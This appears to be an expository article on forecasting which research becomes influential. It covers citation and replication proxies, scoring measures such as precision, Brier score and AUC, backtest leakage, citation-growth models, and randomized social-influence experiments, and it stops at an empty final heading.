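# Forecasting Which Research Will Prove Influential: Track Records and the Problem of Claims That Are Slow to Test

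## What counts as influential research, and how a forecast of it is scored

Forecasting research influence means predicting, soon after research appears, how much effect it will have years later. Journal editors do this when they choose papers to feature, prize committees when they honour a new result, and funders when they back an unproven line of work. Computer scientists have also trained statistical models to predict influence from bibliographic records and, more recently, language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) to predict it from a paper's title and abstract.

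The time between making a forecast of influence and scoring it is its horizon, which may be three years for a citation count and several decades for a Nobel Prize. Scoring also requires choosing what to measure. From here on, "influence" means the later effect of a piece of research as measured by a stated outcome. That outcome is nearly always a proxy, meaning something countable that stands in for the effect people care about.

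### Four outcomes and their gaps

Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, are the usual measure of influence because databases make them easy to count for millions of papers. Counting them as influence assumes that the citing author took something from the cited work, such as a method or a finding. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, call this knowledge flow and list many reasons for citing that don't involve it. In the studies they review, up to half of citations were perfunctory and up to 40% served mainly to persuade. Most studies of citation errors, such as a reference that does not support the sentence it follows, find them in 10% to 20% of citations.

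Citing authors are the people best placed to know what influenced them. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 of them about 17,154 references in their own papers, and they rated 54% of those references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. More heavily cited works were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for a work with 1,000 and 20.6% for a work with 10,000. This is evidence against the concern that raw counts exaggerate the influence of famous papers. Reputation may explain part of the pattern, because when the researchers showed a random share of respondents the citation counts, low counts lowered their opinion of a paper's quality. Such an effect can contribute to cumulative advantage, in which work attracts further citations because it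 is already cited.

Citation databases also introduce errors. According to *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025), a fault has credited articles numbered 1 with citations that belong to other articles, so millions of scientists have each lost a few citations. Some researchers prefer PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. *MIRAI* (2026) uses it as the main outcome because earlier work found it better at identifying milestone papers. PageRank is calculated from the same references, so faults in those references affect it too.

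Prizes record the judgment of experts, which agrees only loosely with citations. In *Can scientific impact be judged prospectively?*, Lee, Vicente and colleagues (2003) compared the 30 winners of a journal's annual best-paper award with its 1,652 other articles from 1970 to 2000. Winners received 1.32 citations a year, compared with 0.59 for the other articles, but the award explained only about 1% of the variation in citation rates, and just one of the 20 most cited articles had won. The committee was not necessarily wrong, since a committee may value rigour or usefulness that citations miss. An award given soon after publication is also a forecast itself, whereas a Nobel Prize usually arrives long after a discovery's effects are clear, so the two are quite different outcomes.

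Several rough counts are used to measure practical use. Besides citations and awards, *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 215,928 pairs for testing predictions, uses references in patents, mentions in news and social media, stars on GitHub, and downloads of datasets and models from Hugging Face. Each of these counts can rise without anyone using the research. Starring a project on GitHub takes one click, and Bornmann and Leibel cite evidence that as many as half the citations in a patent reflect no knowledge flow. The counts also miss some practical use. *SciImpact* leaves out policy documents because access to the records is restricted, and none of its counts would record a doctor changing a prescription after reading a trial.

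Many readers would care most about whether research is true, and researchers measure that mostly by replication, which means asking the same question again with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team retested 274 claims from 164 papers. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. When the team applied thirteen criteria to the same evidence, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling old and new data, so the original result counts toward its own replication. Two other kinds of check use the original data, either rerunning the original analysis or trying alternative ones. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the correlations among the three kinds of check were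 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, so a paper that passes one may well fail another.

Citanion counts are a poor guide to whether research is reliable, whichever check is used. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 45,144 articles and 190 replication attempts and found that citation counts predicted accurate statistics, strong evidence and successful replication only weakly and inconsistently. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that among 80 papers from three replication projects, those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Their press release misreported a total gap of 153 citations as "153 times more", an error that the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024)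 criticized. The post also includes a more serious objection from Carol Ting, that one failed replication does not make a finding false.

The evidence is mixed on whether a paper's citations fall after it fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change, while Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated an average decline of 14% across 228 papers, which grew over time. The second study had a larger sample and covered a longer period, so citations probably do fall, but slowly and modestly. A paper can lose 14% of its citations and still be among the most cited in its field.

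### Influence and counterfactual contribution

A paper can also be true, famous and useful even if the world would have lost little without it. Its counterfactual contribution is what would have been missing, and for how long, if nobody had done the work. In 1964 three groups of physicists independently proposed what became known as the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles acquire mass. All three papers became very influential, but if any one of them had never appeared, physicists would probably still have had the idea that year.

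The sociologist Robert Merton thought it normal for several researchers to make the same discovery independently, because discoveries arrive when accumulated knowledge makes them ready. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) argues from large-scale citation data that breakthroughs are typically multiple. It is hard to say how common such duplicates are. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), the researchers read 80 highly cited papers that their algorithm had matched as likely duplicates. They judged 34 to be independent simultaneous discoveries and another 30 to be cases of the same authors spreading a finding over several papers. Because the algorithm had picked the candidates, these figures can't be used to estimate the rate of simultaneous discovery in science as a whole.

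The distinction between a paper's influence and the difference it made matters most to a funder. A forecaster could do well on citations by choosing solid papers in a crowded, fashionable area where a rival group was a month behind, but almost everything a grant funded on that advice would have come anyway. Nearly all published track records measure influence, because it leaves records such as citations, whereas there is no record of what would have happened without the paper.

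### Why a few papers hold much of the total

Most papers receive few citations, and a small number receive very many. In psychology, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years and 1.3% receive more than 50. One reason is that the effects of the factors that drive citations multiply together. A paper with twice the usual audience, in a journal with twice the usual reach, on a topic growing at twice the usual rate, starts with an eightfold advantage. The gap then widens through cumulative advantage, the tendency of papers that are already well cited to attract more citations.

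When many factors multiply, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that citation counts roughly follow this distribution in every field they examined, with a variance of about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. In a lognormal distribution with that variance, the median paper receives about half the average number of citations, and about 72% of papers fall below the average. The top 5% of papers receive about 31% of all citations, and the top 1% receive about 12%.

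Averages also differ greatly between fields. Radicchi and colleagues counted a mean of 5.65 citations for aerospace engineering articles from 1999 and 38.67 for developmental biology articles from the same year. They therefore divide each article's citations, c, by the mean for its field and publication year, c₀:

relative citation score = c ÷ c₀

An aerospace article with 20 citations then scores 3.54, while a developmental biology article with 100 scores about 2.6. Average citation counts also differ by publication year. Haematology articles from 1990 averaged 41.05 citations and those from 2004 averaged 15.66, largely because the older articles had had more time to collect them.

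Dividing by the mean works less well than hoped. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports that the rescaled curves match in the early years after publication but drift apart later. Ranking papers within a field and year avoids this problem, because the top 5% always contains the same share of papers, whatever the shape of the curve. Many studies therefore define success as reaching the top 5% or 10%, though researchers still have to decide where one field ends and the next begins.

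### Scoring a list of picks

Suppose a forecaster looks at 2,000 new papers from one field and year and flags 50 as likely to prove influential. A paper counts as influential if it is in the top 5% of this group by citations after ten years, so 100 papers will qualify. The tally after ten years is as follows.

| | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 85 | 1,865 | 1,950 |
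| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Four measures come straight from this table:

- Base rate = all successes ÷ all papers = 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%
- Precision = flagged successes ÷ all flagged papers = 15 ÷ 50 = 30%
- Recall = flagged successes ÷ all successes = 15 ÷ 100 = 15%
- Lift = precision ÷ base rate = 30% ÷ 5% = 6

The forecaster's 50 picks included 15 influential papers, whereas 50 random picks would have included two or three on average. But the other 35 picks did not prove influential, and the forecaster missed 85 of the 100 papers that did. With only 50 picks, recall could not have exceeded 50%. Lift could not have exceeded 20, because precision cannot exceed 100% and the maximum lift is therefore one divided by the base rate. This means a lift of 6 on a 5% outcome is not directly comparable to a lift of 1.8 on a 50% outcome, where the maximum is 2.

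Fifty picks is also a small sample. With precision p, number of picks n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here it runs from about 19% to 44%, so the lift is roughly between 4 and 9. Chance does not explain the record, but lists of this length are too short to distinguish a forecaster with 25% precision from one with 35%.

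### Scoring probabilities and rankings

Some forecasters give each paper a probability instead of a yes or no. Their forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as stated: of all the papers given a 30% chance, about 30% succeed. A common way to score the probabilities themselves is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

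Here N is the number of papers, pᵢ is the probability given to paper i, and yᵢ is 1 if the paper succeeded and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

The Brier score is easy to misread when successes are rare. Suppose a forecaster knows only the base rate and gives each of the 2,000 papers a 5% chance of success. The 100 successes each contribute 0.95², or 0.9025, and the other 1,900 papers each contribute 0.05², or 0.0025. The total is 95, which divided by 2,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0475. That score looks excellent and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the papers that will succeed from those that won't.

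If the skilled forecaster assigns the correct probabilities, 30% to each of the 50 flagged papers and about 4.4% to each of the rest, the Brier score improves only to 0.0459. If the same forecaster had overconfidently given each flagged paper 100% and every other paper 0%, 120 forecasts would have been completely wrong and the score would have been 0.06, worse than giving every paper the base rate. A Brier score for a rare outcome therefore means little without the base-rate score for comparison.

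AUC, short for area under the curve, ignores the probabilities and looks only at the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The list of 50 picks, treated as a ranking with two levels, has an AUC of only 0.57 despite its lift of 6, because AUC covers the whole field and the forecaster didn't rank the other 1,950 papers. A rule can also have a high AUC even though most of its picks fail. For example, a rule that flags 80 of the 100 successes and 380 of the 1,900 failures has an AUC of 0.80, but about five out of six of its picks fail.

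Zhu and colleagues ask a model which of two papers had more impact. For citations, they use only pairs in which both papers have at least ten citations and one has at least twice as many as the other. Random guessing would get half of these pairs right. A model that gets 80% right could still do poorly at finding the top 5% of papers in a field, because that task also includes near-ties and papers with few citations.

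Beating chance is a low bar, so it is more informative to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could apply, such as ranking papers by their existing citations. If 14 of that rule's 50 picks had succeeded in the example, the forecaster's expertise would have added only one success.

### Testing on the past and on the future

A retrospective test applies a method to old papers whose later influence is already known. The researcher withholds everything that happened after, say, 2010, uses the method to predict which papers became influential, and compares the predictions with the record. This way, the researcher can test thousands of papers in an afternoon. A prospective forecast is recorded before anyone could know the outcome, so researchers have to wait to score it.

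The weakness of retrospective tests is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the predictor and inflates its score. The obvious form is a data error, such as giving the model an author's present citation total instead of the total at the time of the forecast. *LLM4Impact* (2026), which uses two million papers from 2005 to 2020, guards against this by resetting every citation count to its value in the year the paper appeared. Leakage can also come from the person who builds the model. Someone who builds one today to predict the influential papers of 2010 already knows which topics took off, and may unintentionally choose inputs that favor them.

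Language models bring a form of leakage that is harder to remove, because their training text may describe what became of a paper. *LLM4Impact* argues that language models cannot recall citation counts, since they score poorly on its task without further training. This is weak evidence, because some memory of the outcomes could still have improved those poor scores.

A model that partly remembers an outcome can score much better in a backtest than its forecasting ability warrants. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this memory as a pull from the forecast the model would have made without it towards the true outcome. If the pull covers a fraction w of the distance, the error is multiplied by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². For a paper that succeeded after an honest forecast of 5%, a pull of one half moves the forecast to 52.5% and cuts the squared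 error from 0.90 to 0.23, which is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring.

Auditors usually look for such leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using general forecasting questions whose answers all came after that date, so none could have leaked. Four of the five still failed, because a model's training data is more informative about the period close to where the data ends, which legitimately improves its scores there. Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can never separate this effect from leakage, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the test, such as a comparable model whose training data ends earlier.

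Prospective forecasts avoid this problem, but they are few, they take years to score, and a public forecast can draw attention to the papers it names. Determining whether a forecast predicted a paper's influence or helped cause it requires a controlled experiment in which the papers that get the attention are chosen at random.

Both designs have to deal with censoring, which occurs when an outcome has not yet had time to appear. For example, a two-year-old paper with six citations cannot yet be judged a failure on a ten-year horizon. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) drops papers from 2022 onwards from its three-year citation counts for this reason, but keeps every year in its ten-year counts, so the newer papers there have had less than ten years to collect citations. Comparing each paper with others of the same age removes part of the distortion, but does not help with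 papers that go unnoticed for a long time before the field recognises them, which Radicchi and colleagues, following common usage, call sleeping beauties.

### What makes a claim hard to test

The most familiar obstacle to scoring forecasts is the long wait for results. By the time a thirty-year forecast can be scored, the forecaster may have retired and the method may be obsolete, so the score is little help in deciding whom to trust now.

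Vagueness does more harm than slowness, because waiting does not make a vague forecast easier to score. "This work will transform the field" has no date, threshold or specific outcome, so an admirer and a sceptic can score it differently forever. Even a careful claim that sounds definite, such as "This finding will replicate", can leave the scoring criterion open. The choice among thirteen reasonable criteria for replication changed the success rate by 46 percentage points.

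Forecasts of rare outcomes are hard to judge from a small track record. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 papers a 1% chance of leading to a major prize, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first is right, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 wins; if the second is right, the chance is 95%. The most likely result either way is no winners, which would barely favour one forecaster over the other even though their estimates differ tenfold. It would take several hundred papers to tell which is right.

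Some outcomes can never be observed. Nobody can see what would have happened if a paper had not existed, and a funder that rejects a proposal seldom learns what the project would have found. When a panel's picks do well, the record doesn't show how the proposals it rejected would have done.

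## Mathematical models of how citations grow

A mathematical model of citation growth uses assumptions about how authors choose what to cite to calculate how many citations each paper should collect. Forecasters use such models to predict a paper's future citations from its early record. Theorists also use them to estimate how accurate a forecast could be with perfect information about the paper.

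### Why a field's first papers attract the most citations

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, published the basic model of cumulative advantage in 1976. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied a slightly more general version, which works like this:

1. Papers in a field appear one after another, and each new paper cites m earlier ones on average.
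2. The chance that a new paper cites a particular earlier paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations the earlier paper already has and r is a positive constant.

Without the constant r, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price set r at 1, which makes a paper with nine citations ten times as likely as an uncited one to receive the next citation.

These rules ignore what a paper contains, so papers differ only in when they appear and in their luck. Once n papers exist, they hold about n × m citations between them, and their combined weight in the draw is n(m + r). The next paper gives out m citations. A paper that already has k can therefore expect to receive

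m(k + r) ÷ n(m + r)

of them. An early paper has few competitors, so n is small and its share is large. The citations it gains in that period raise k, which keeps its share high after competitors arrive. Adding up these gains for the paper that was number i in the sequence gives

expected citations = r × [(n/i)^(m/(m + r)) − 1]

Newman fitted the model to 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that began growing rapidly in the late 1990s. The fit gave r = 6.38 and an exponent of about 0.78. With those values, the 24th paper in the sequence should have about 227 citations, the 241st about 32 and the 1,204th, halfway through, about 5.

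The real counts followed a similar pattern. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations, the next 10% 26 and the latest 10% 0.08. The second group appeared only a little later than the first, so the extra time to collect citations explains little of the drop from 101 to 26. Some of the drop is probably due to how Newman assembled the papers, because he started from five early papers that were already well cited and added the papers that cited them.

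The effect depends on the early papers being the only ones available to cite. Newman found it in research on strange matter, a branch of particle physics, over 24 years. He found no sign of it in research on adult neural stem cells, apparently because those papers joined a larger existing literature on neural stem cells. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) lists adult neural stem cells among the fields that show the effect, but Newman's data do not support that.

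Newman joked that a scientist who wants fame should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field rather than an outstanding one in this year's. The advice is hard to follow because the model takes a field's growth as given and can't predict which fields will grow, and the first papers in a field that never grows get few citations. Some papers published late in a field's growth received far more citations than the model predicts, and Newman tentatively forecast that such papers would prove influential.

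### Adding fitness and ageing

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published a theory of superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance. The field was already established, but their paper came to define it. Price's model cannot explain this because it assumes all papers are equally good. It also lets papers attract citations forever, whereas most are eventually cited less.

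Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model that corrects both faults. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, who include all three of its creators, give the clearest version of the rule. At time t after publication, a paper with c citations attracts new ones at the rate

λ × P(t) × (c + m)

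Here λ is the paper's fitness, P(t) is a curve that rises and then falls as the paper ages, and m is the typical number of references in a paper, which both teams set at 30. It has the same role as r in Price's model and lets uncited papers get started. Solving for the total number of citations by time t gives

c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

The function Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given value. It climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. Each paper has its own three parameters:

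- **Fitness (λ)** is how strongly the paper attracts citations compared with others. It covers everything that makes researchers cite a paper, including its novelty, its importance and the size of its audience.
- **Immediacy (μ)** sets when the citations arrive, with the bulk coming by about exp(μ). Despite the name, a higher value means a slower start.
- **Longevity (σ)** sets how widely the citations are spread over time.

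Differences in fitness let a later paper overtake earlier ones. They also bring the model closer to the lognormal distribution that Radicchi and colleagues observed. Price's model produces a power law, but Wang and Barabási explain that citation counts are lognormal if fitness follows a bell curve.

As a paper gets very old, Φ approaches 1 and its total approaches

eventual citations = m × (exp(λ) − 1)

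In this model, a paper's eventual citation total doesn't depend on immediacy or longevity, so two papers with the same fitness should end up with the same total however quickly they start. Wang, Song and Barabási tested this on papers from 1990 with a fitness near 1 in three journals of very different prestige. Papers in *Cell*, the most prestigious of the three, had more citations at first, but by year 20 the groups had largely converged. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had estimated fitness from citation records.

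That dependence on citation records also limits the model's usefulness for forecasting. Nobody can measure a new paper's fitness by reading it, so the model can't predict its citations until some have arrived.

Small errors in fitness also cause large errors in the forecast, because fitness is an exponent in the formula. With m = 30, a fitness of 2 gives 30 × (7.39 − 1), or about 192 eventual citations. Overestimating that fitness by 10%, as 2.2, raises the forecast by 26%, to about 241. For a paper with a fitness of 3, the same 10% error raises the forecast by 37%, from 573 citations to 783. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to errors in fitness for highly cited papers, the ones forecasters most want to find.

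### Forecasting from a short record

Wang, Song and Barabási first fitted the formula to the complete records of 7,775 physics papers from 1950 to 1980 that had each received more than 30 citations within 30 years. After they rescaled each record by its own three parameters, the records fell along a single curve. One formula can therefore describe many different citation histories, but a formula with three adjustable numbers per paper can fit the past well without predicting the future.

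Their forecasting test used 4,492 physics papers from the 1960s with at least ten citations in their first five years. The researchers fitted the parameters to each paper's early citations and projected a range of likely totals for year 30. The actual total fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. The main text says the fits used five years of citations, but a figure caption says ten, so it is unclear whether the forecasts covered 25 years or 20.

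The range extended two standard deviations from the central forecast, which should capture about 95% of outcomes if the stated uncertainty is right. The result is therefore good evidence of calibration but weaker evidence of precision, because a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. Three older growth curves, some borrowed from research on how new products spread, did much worse. Each gave forecasts that were more than two standard deviations too low for over half of the papers.

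Requiring ten early citations made the test easier because it excluded papers that start slowly. The same study found that early counts understate how often the most successful papers, those with 400 or more citations after 30 years, are eventually cited.

Two invented papers show why a short record can mislead. Paper A has λ = 2, μ = 1.61 and σ = 1, with time measured in years. Paper B has λ = 4, μ = 2.54 and σ = 1.37. The formula gives them these totals:

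| Citations by | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Year 3 | 25 | 24 |
| Year 4 | 38 | 37 |
| Year 5 | 52 | 51 |
| Year 10 | 106 | 138 |
| Year 30 | 176 | 538 |
| Eventually | 192 | 1,608 |

For five years, a modest paper that peaks early and a major paper that has yet to peak have almost identical citation records, so one or two chance citations may determine which paper's curve fits the data best.

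A separate team, Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), found that this happens often with real papers. In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, they repeated the analysis and got unreasonable parameters for 14.75% of papers, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. If time is in years, a μ of 5 means the bulk of a paper's citations take about 148 years to arrive. A λ of 10 means more than 660,000 eventual citations. The prediction errors for these papers were very large, and the team concluded that the model did worse than using a paper's short-term citations to approximate its long-term total.

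*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributes the errors to overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits chance variation in a small amount of data. It says that standard methods prevent this, that the model can identify the papers at risk, and that the model beats the simple rule even without the correction. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the uncorrected model beats the simple rule. Part of the explanation may be how they averaged the errors, since a few very bad forecasts can make the average error large even when most forecasts are good. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the uncorrected model did well on most papers but had very large errors on a handful.

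Their correction uses what is known about papers in general to restrain the estimate for each one. Without it, the estimated fitness is

λ = n ÷ X

where n is the number of citations so far and X is a measure of how much opportunity the paper has had to attract them. With it, the estimate becomes

λ = (n + a) ÷ (X + b)

where a and b come from the whole collection of papers. Suppose a paper has five citations and X is 0.5, so that the uncorrected fitness is 10. For 1960s papers in the journal *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Shen and colleagues estimated a = 4.76 and b = 4.44, which would bring the fitness down to about 2. As citations accumulate, n and X grow and the correction matters less.

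The corrected model had a lower average error than the original model and two standard statistical methods on three collections of physics papers. Given ten years of citations for papers from the 1960s, it predicted their totals over the following ten years with an average error of about 8%. For *Reviews of Modern Physics*, the error rose from 7.5% for papers from the 1950s to 12% for those from the 1980s. Shen and colleagues attribute this rise to citations becoming more unequal.

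An 8% error in a cumulative total is less impressive than it looks, because the total includes citations the forecaster has already seen. If a paper has 100 citations after ten years and 120 after twenty, a forecast that it will never be cited again is wrong by only 17%. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, raised this objection to forecasts of the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Because the h-index can never fall, a scientist's present score determines much of the future one. Using 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics, they found that such forecasts had substantially less predictive power than claimed. Scoring only the new citations would be a harder and more useful test.

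### Where a scientist's most cited paper falls

Funders often back individual scientists, and would like to know when a scientist's best-known work is likely to come. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found that it can come at any point. If a scientist publishes 50 papers, each one, from the first to the last, has a 2% chance of being the most cited. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative work, including film and music.

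The rule applies to the order of papers, not to age. A scientist who publishes 30 of those 50 papers before turning 40 has a 60% chance of having written the most cited one by then. Early success can therefore result from early productivity alone.

The size of the success is more predictable than its timing. Sinatra and colleagues describe a paper's citations after ten years as the product of two numbers:

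citations after ten years = Q × p

The factor p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q belongs to the scientist and stays constant through the career. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of methods for predicting scientists' influence, gives the formula for estimating it:

Q = exp(average of ln c − average of ln p)

where c is the citation count of each of the scientist's papers. Because the formula averages logarithms, one hit does little for Q. A scientist with nine papers at 10 citations and one at 1,000 has an ordinary average of 109 citations per paper, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only about 16. A high Q requires consistently well-cited work, and a forecaster can estimate it from a scientist's existing papers and use it to predict later ones.

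Researchers disagree about what Q measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) treats it as a claim about hidden talent and objects that Sinatra and colleagues compared it with only one model of chance, in which every paper draws its citations from a common pool. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers' lists, and the critique argues that copying on this scale could make scientific success completely random. Q could also reflect a famous laboratory or well-connected co-authors. A forecaster can use a stable difference between scientists without knowing its cause, but a funder who wants to find talent needs to know the cause.

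Because the timing of an author's biggest success is random, a paper's position in a career doesn't help identify that success. But someone who reads the paper may still see that it is unusually good.

### How much comes from missing data and how much from chance

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked information that would have helped, or because chance decided the outcome. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, proposed a way to separate the two. They use "skill" for all the stable properties of an item that affect its success, and "luck" for whatever variation remains among items with equal skill. The best possible forecast then has

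R² = 1 − (average variation among items of equal skill ÷ total variation)

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. It is 1 if skill decides everything and 0 if luck does.

They tested this on Twitter (now X), measuring the success of a post containing a link by how many times other users passed it on. They had 852 million posts from February 2015, far more data than exists for most forecasting problems. A model using only information about the content had an R² below 0.05. Their best model reached 0.48, and almost all of that came from how widely the user's earlier posts had spread. Adding more information barely helped, so they suspected that much of the remaining variation was luck.

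Real data can't establish the limit of prediction, because someone might always find a better predictor. The researchers therefore simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users, which let them control each post's quality and run the same post from the same user 1,000 times. When all posts had equal quality, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. When quality varied by 15% from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact quality. This is probably because the better posts spread further and their results varied more.

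The unexplained 0.40 is due entirely to chance, because the forecaster already had all the relevant information. Predictions were worse when information was incomplete. In another set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of quality grew from 20% to 30%. These figures come from a simplified model of one website, so they should not be read as limits on prediction in science. Nobody has rerun the history of a scientific field, though researchers have done something close to it with songs.

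For citations, the model of Wang, Song and Barabási allows a rough comparison. In the version by Shen and colleagues, each citation is a random event, so it is possible to calculate how much totals would vary among papers with identical parameters. For eventual citations the standard deviation is

√(m × exp(λ) × (exp(λ) − 1))

For paper A in the table, with λ = 2 and m = 30, the standard deviation is about 38 citations around an expected total of 192. A forecaster who knew the paper's fitness exactly would still often be wrong by about 20%. That error is due to chance, so further study of the paper would not remove it. The error from missing data can be much larger. Papers A and B could not be told apart by their citation records after five years, yet their eventual totals differ by more than 1,400 citations.

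Waiting reduces both kinds of error. By year ten the two records have diverged, and they already include any lucky early citations. If paper A's parameters are known, the standard deviation of its eventual total drops from 38 to about 20 once it has its 52 citations at year five.

Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking" and distinguish it from forecasting before the process begins. Peeking amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. It may help a reader decide which five-year-old papers to study, but it cannot help a funder choose which project to support, and it comes too late for anyone who wanted to act on a paper when it was new.

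Some causes of a paper's success arise after the forecast. Citations to the 1957 theory of superconductivity had dwindled by 1985. The following year, physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and interest in the old paper revived. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model cannot account for such revivals. A forecaster in 1980 could not have predicted this one, even with complete knowledge of the paper and its citation record.

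## Experiments on whether early attention creates later success

Papers that attract attention early tend to collect more citations later. Early attention may be a sign of quality, because readers notice good work quickly. It may also produce success, because people read what others are reading and can only cite what they have come across. Suppose a journal features 20 new papers and most of them become influential. The editors judged well if attention is only a sign of quality, but if attention produces success, they might have done nearly as well by featuring 20 papers at random.

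Citation records alone rarely show whether early attention creates later success, since the papers that got early attention were often better to begin with. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they assign attention at random.

### The same songs in separate worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The 14,341 participants were mostly teenagers and other users of a teen-interest site. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. Visitors in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in the social influence condition also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site split this second group at random into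 eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

All eight worlds had the same songs and equivalent audiences, so neither the songs nor the listeners could explain why a song did better in one world than in another. The experiment measured each song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition, where nobody could see what others had chosen.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in a grid in random order, then listing them by number of downloads, which made popularity much more noticeable. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

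The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In an example Watts later gave, a song ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. Ranks varied most for songs of middling quality. A forecaster who knew every song's exact quality could therefore have ruled out the worst ones but not named the hits. Within a single world, though, listeners appeared to agree about what was good, so the winners would have looked predictable in hindsight.

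*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people tried but had no material effect on whether people downloaded a song after trying it. If researchers behave similarly, a list of promising papers will bring those papers more readers, but each reader will be no more likely to find them useful.

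In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and in some worlds the researchers inverted the rankings so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead.

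### Giving away success at random

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues reported field experiments on the fundraising site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). They gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success, such as a donation, a good rating, an award or a batch of signatures, and compared them with others that got nothing.

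An early success generally led to more success. According to the university's press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), doubling the funding did not double later success, and help had much more effect on those who started with very little. Most new papers start with little attention, so a list that names obscure papers may change their prospects more than one that names papers that are already widely discussed.

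The petitions were the weakest case. Giving petitions extra signatures had no significant effect on their signing rate, perhaps because the sample of 200 petitions was too small. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 petitions and a wider range of added signatures. This time, petitions given more signatures by the researchers later attracted more from the public, but the effect was small.

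### From songs to papers

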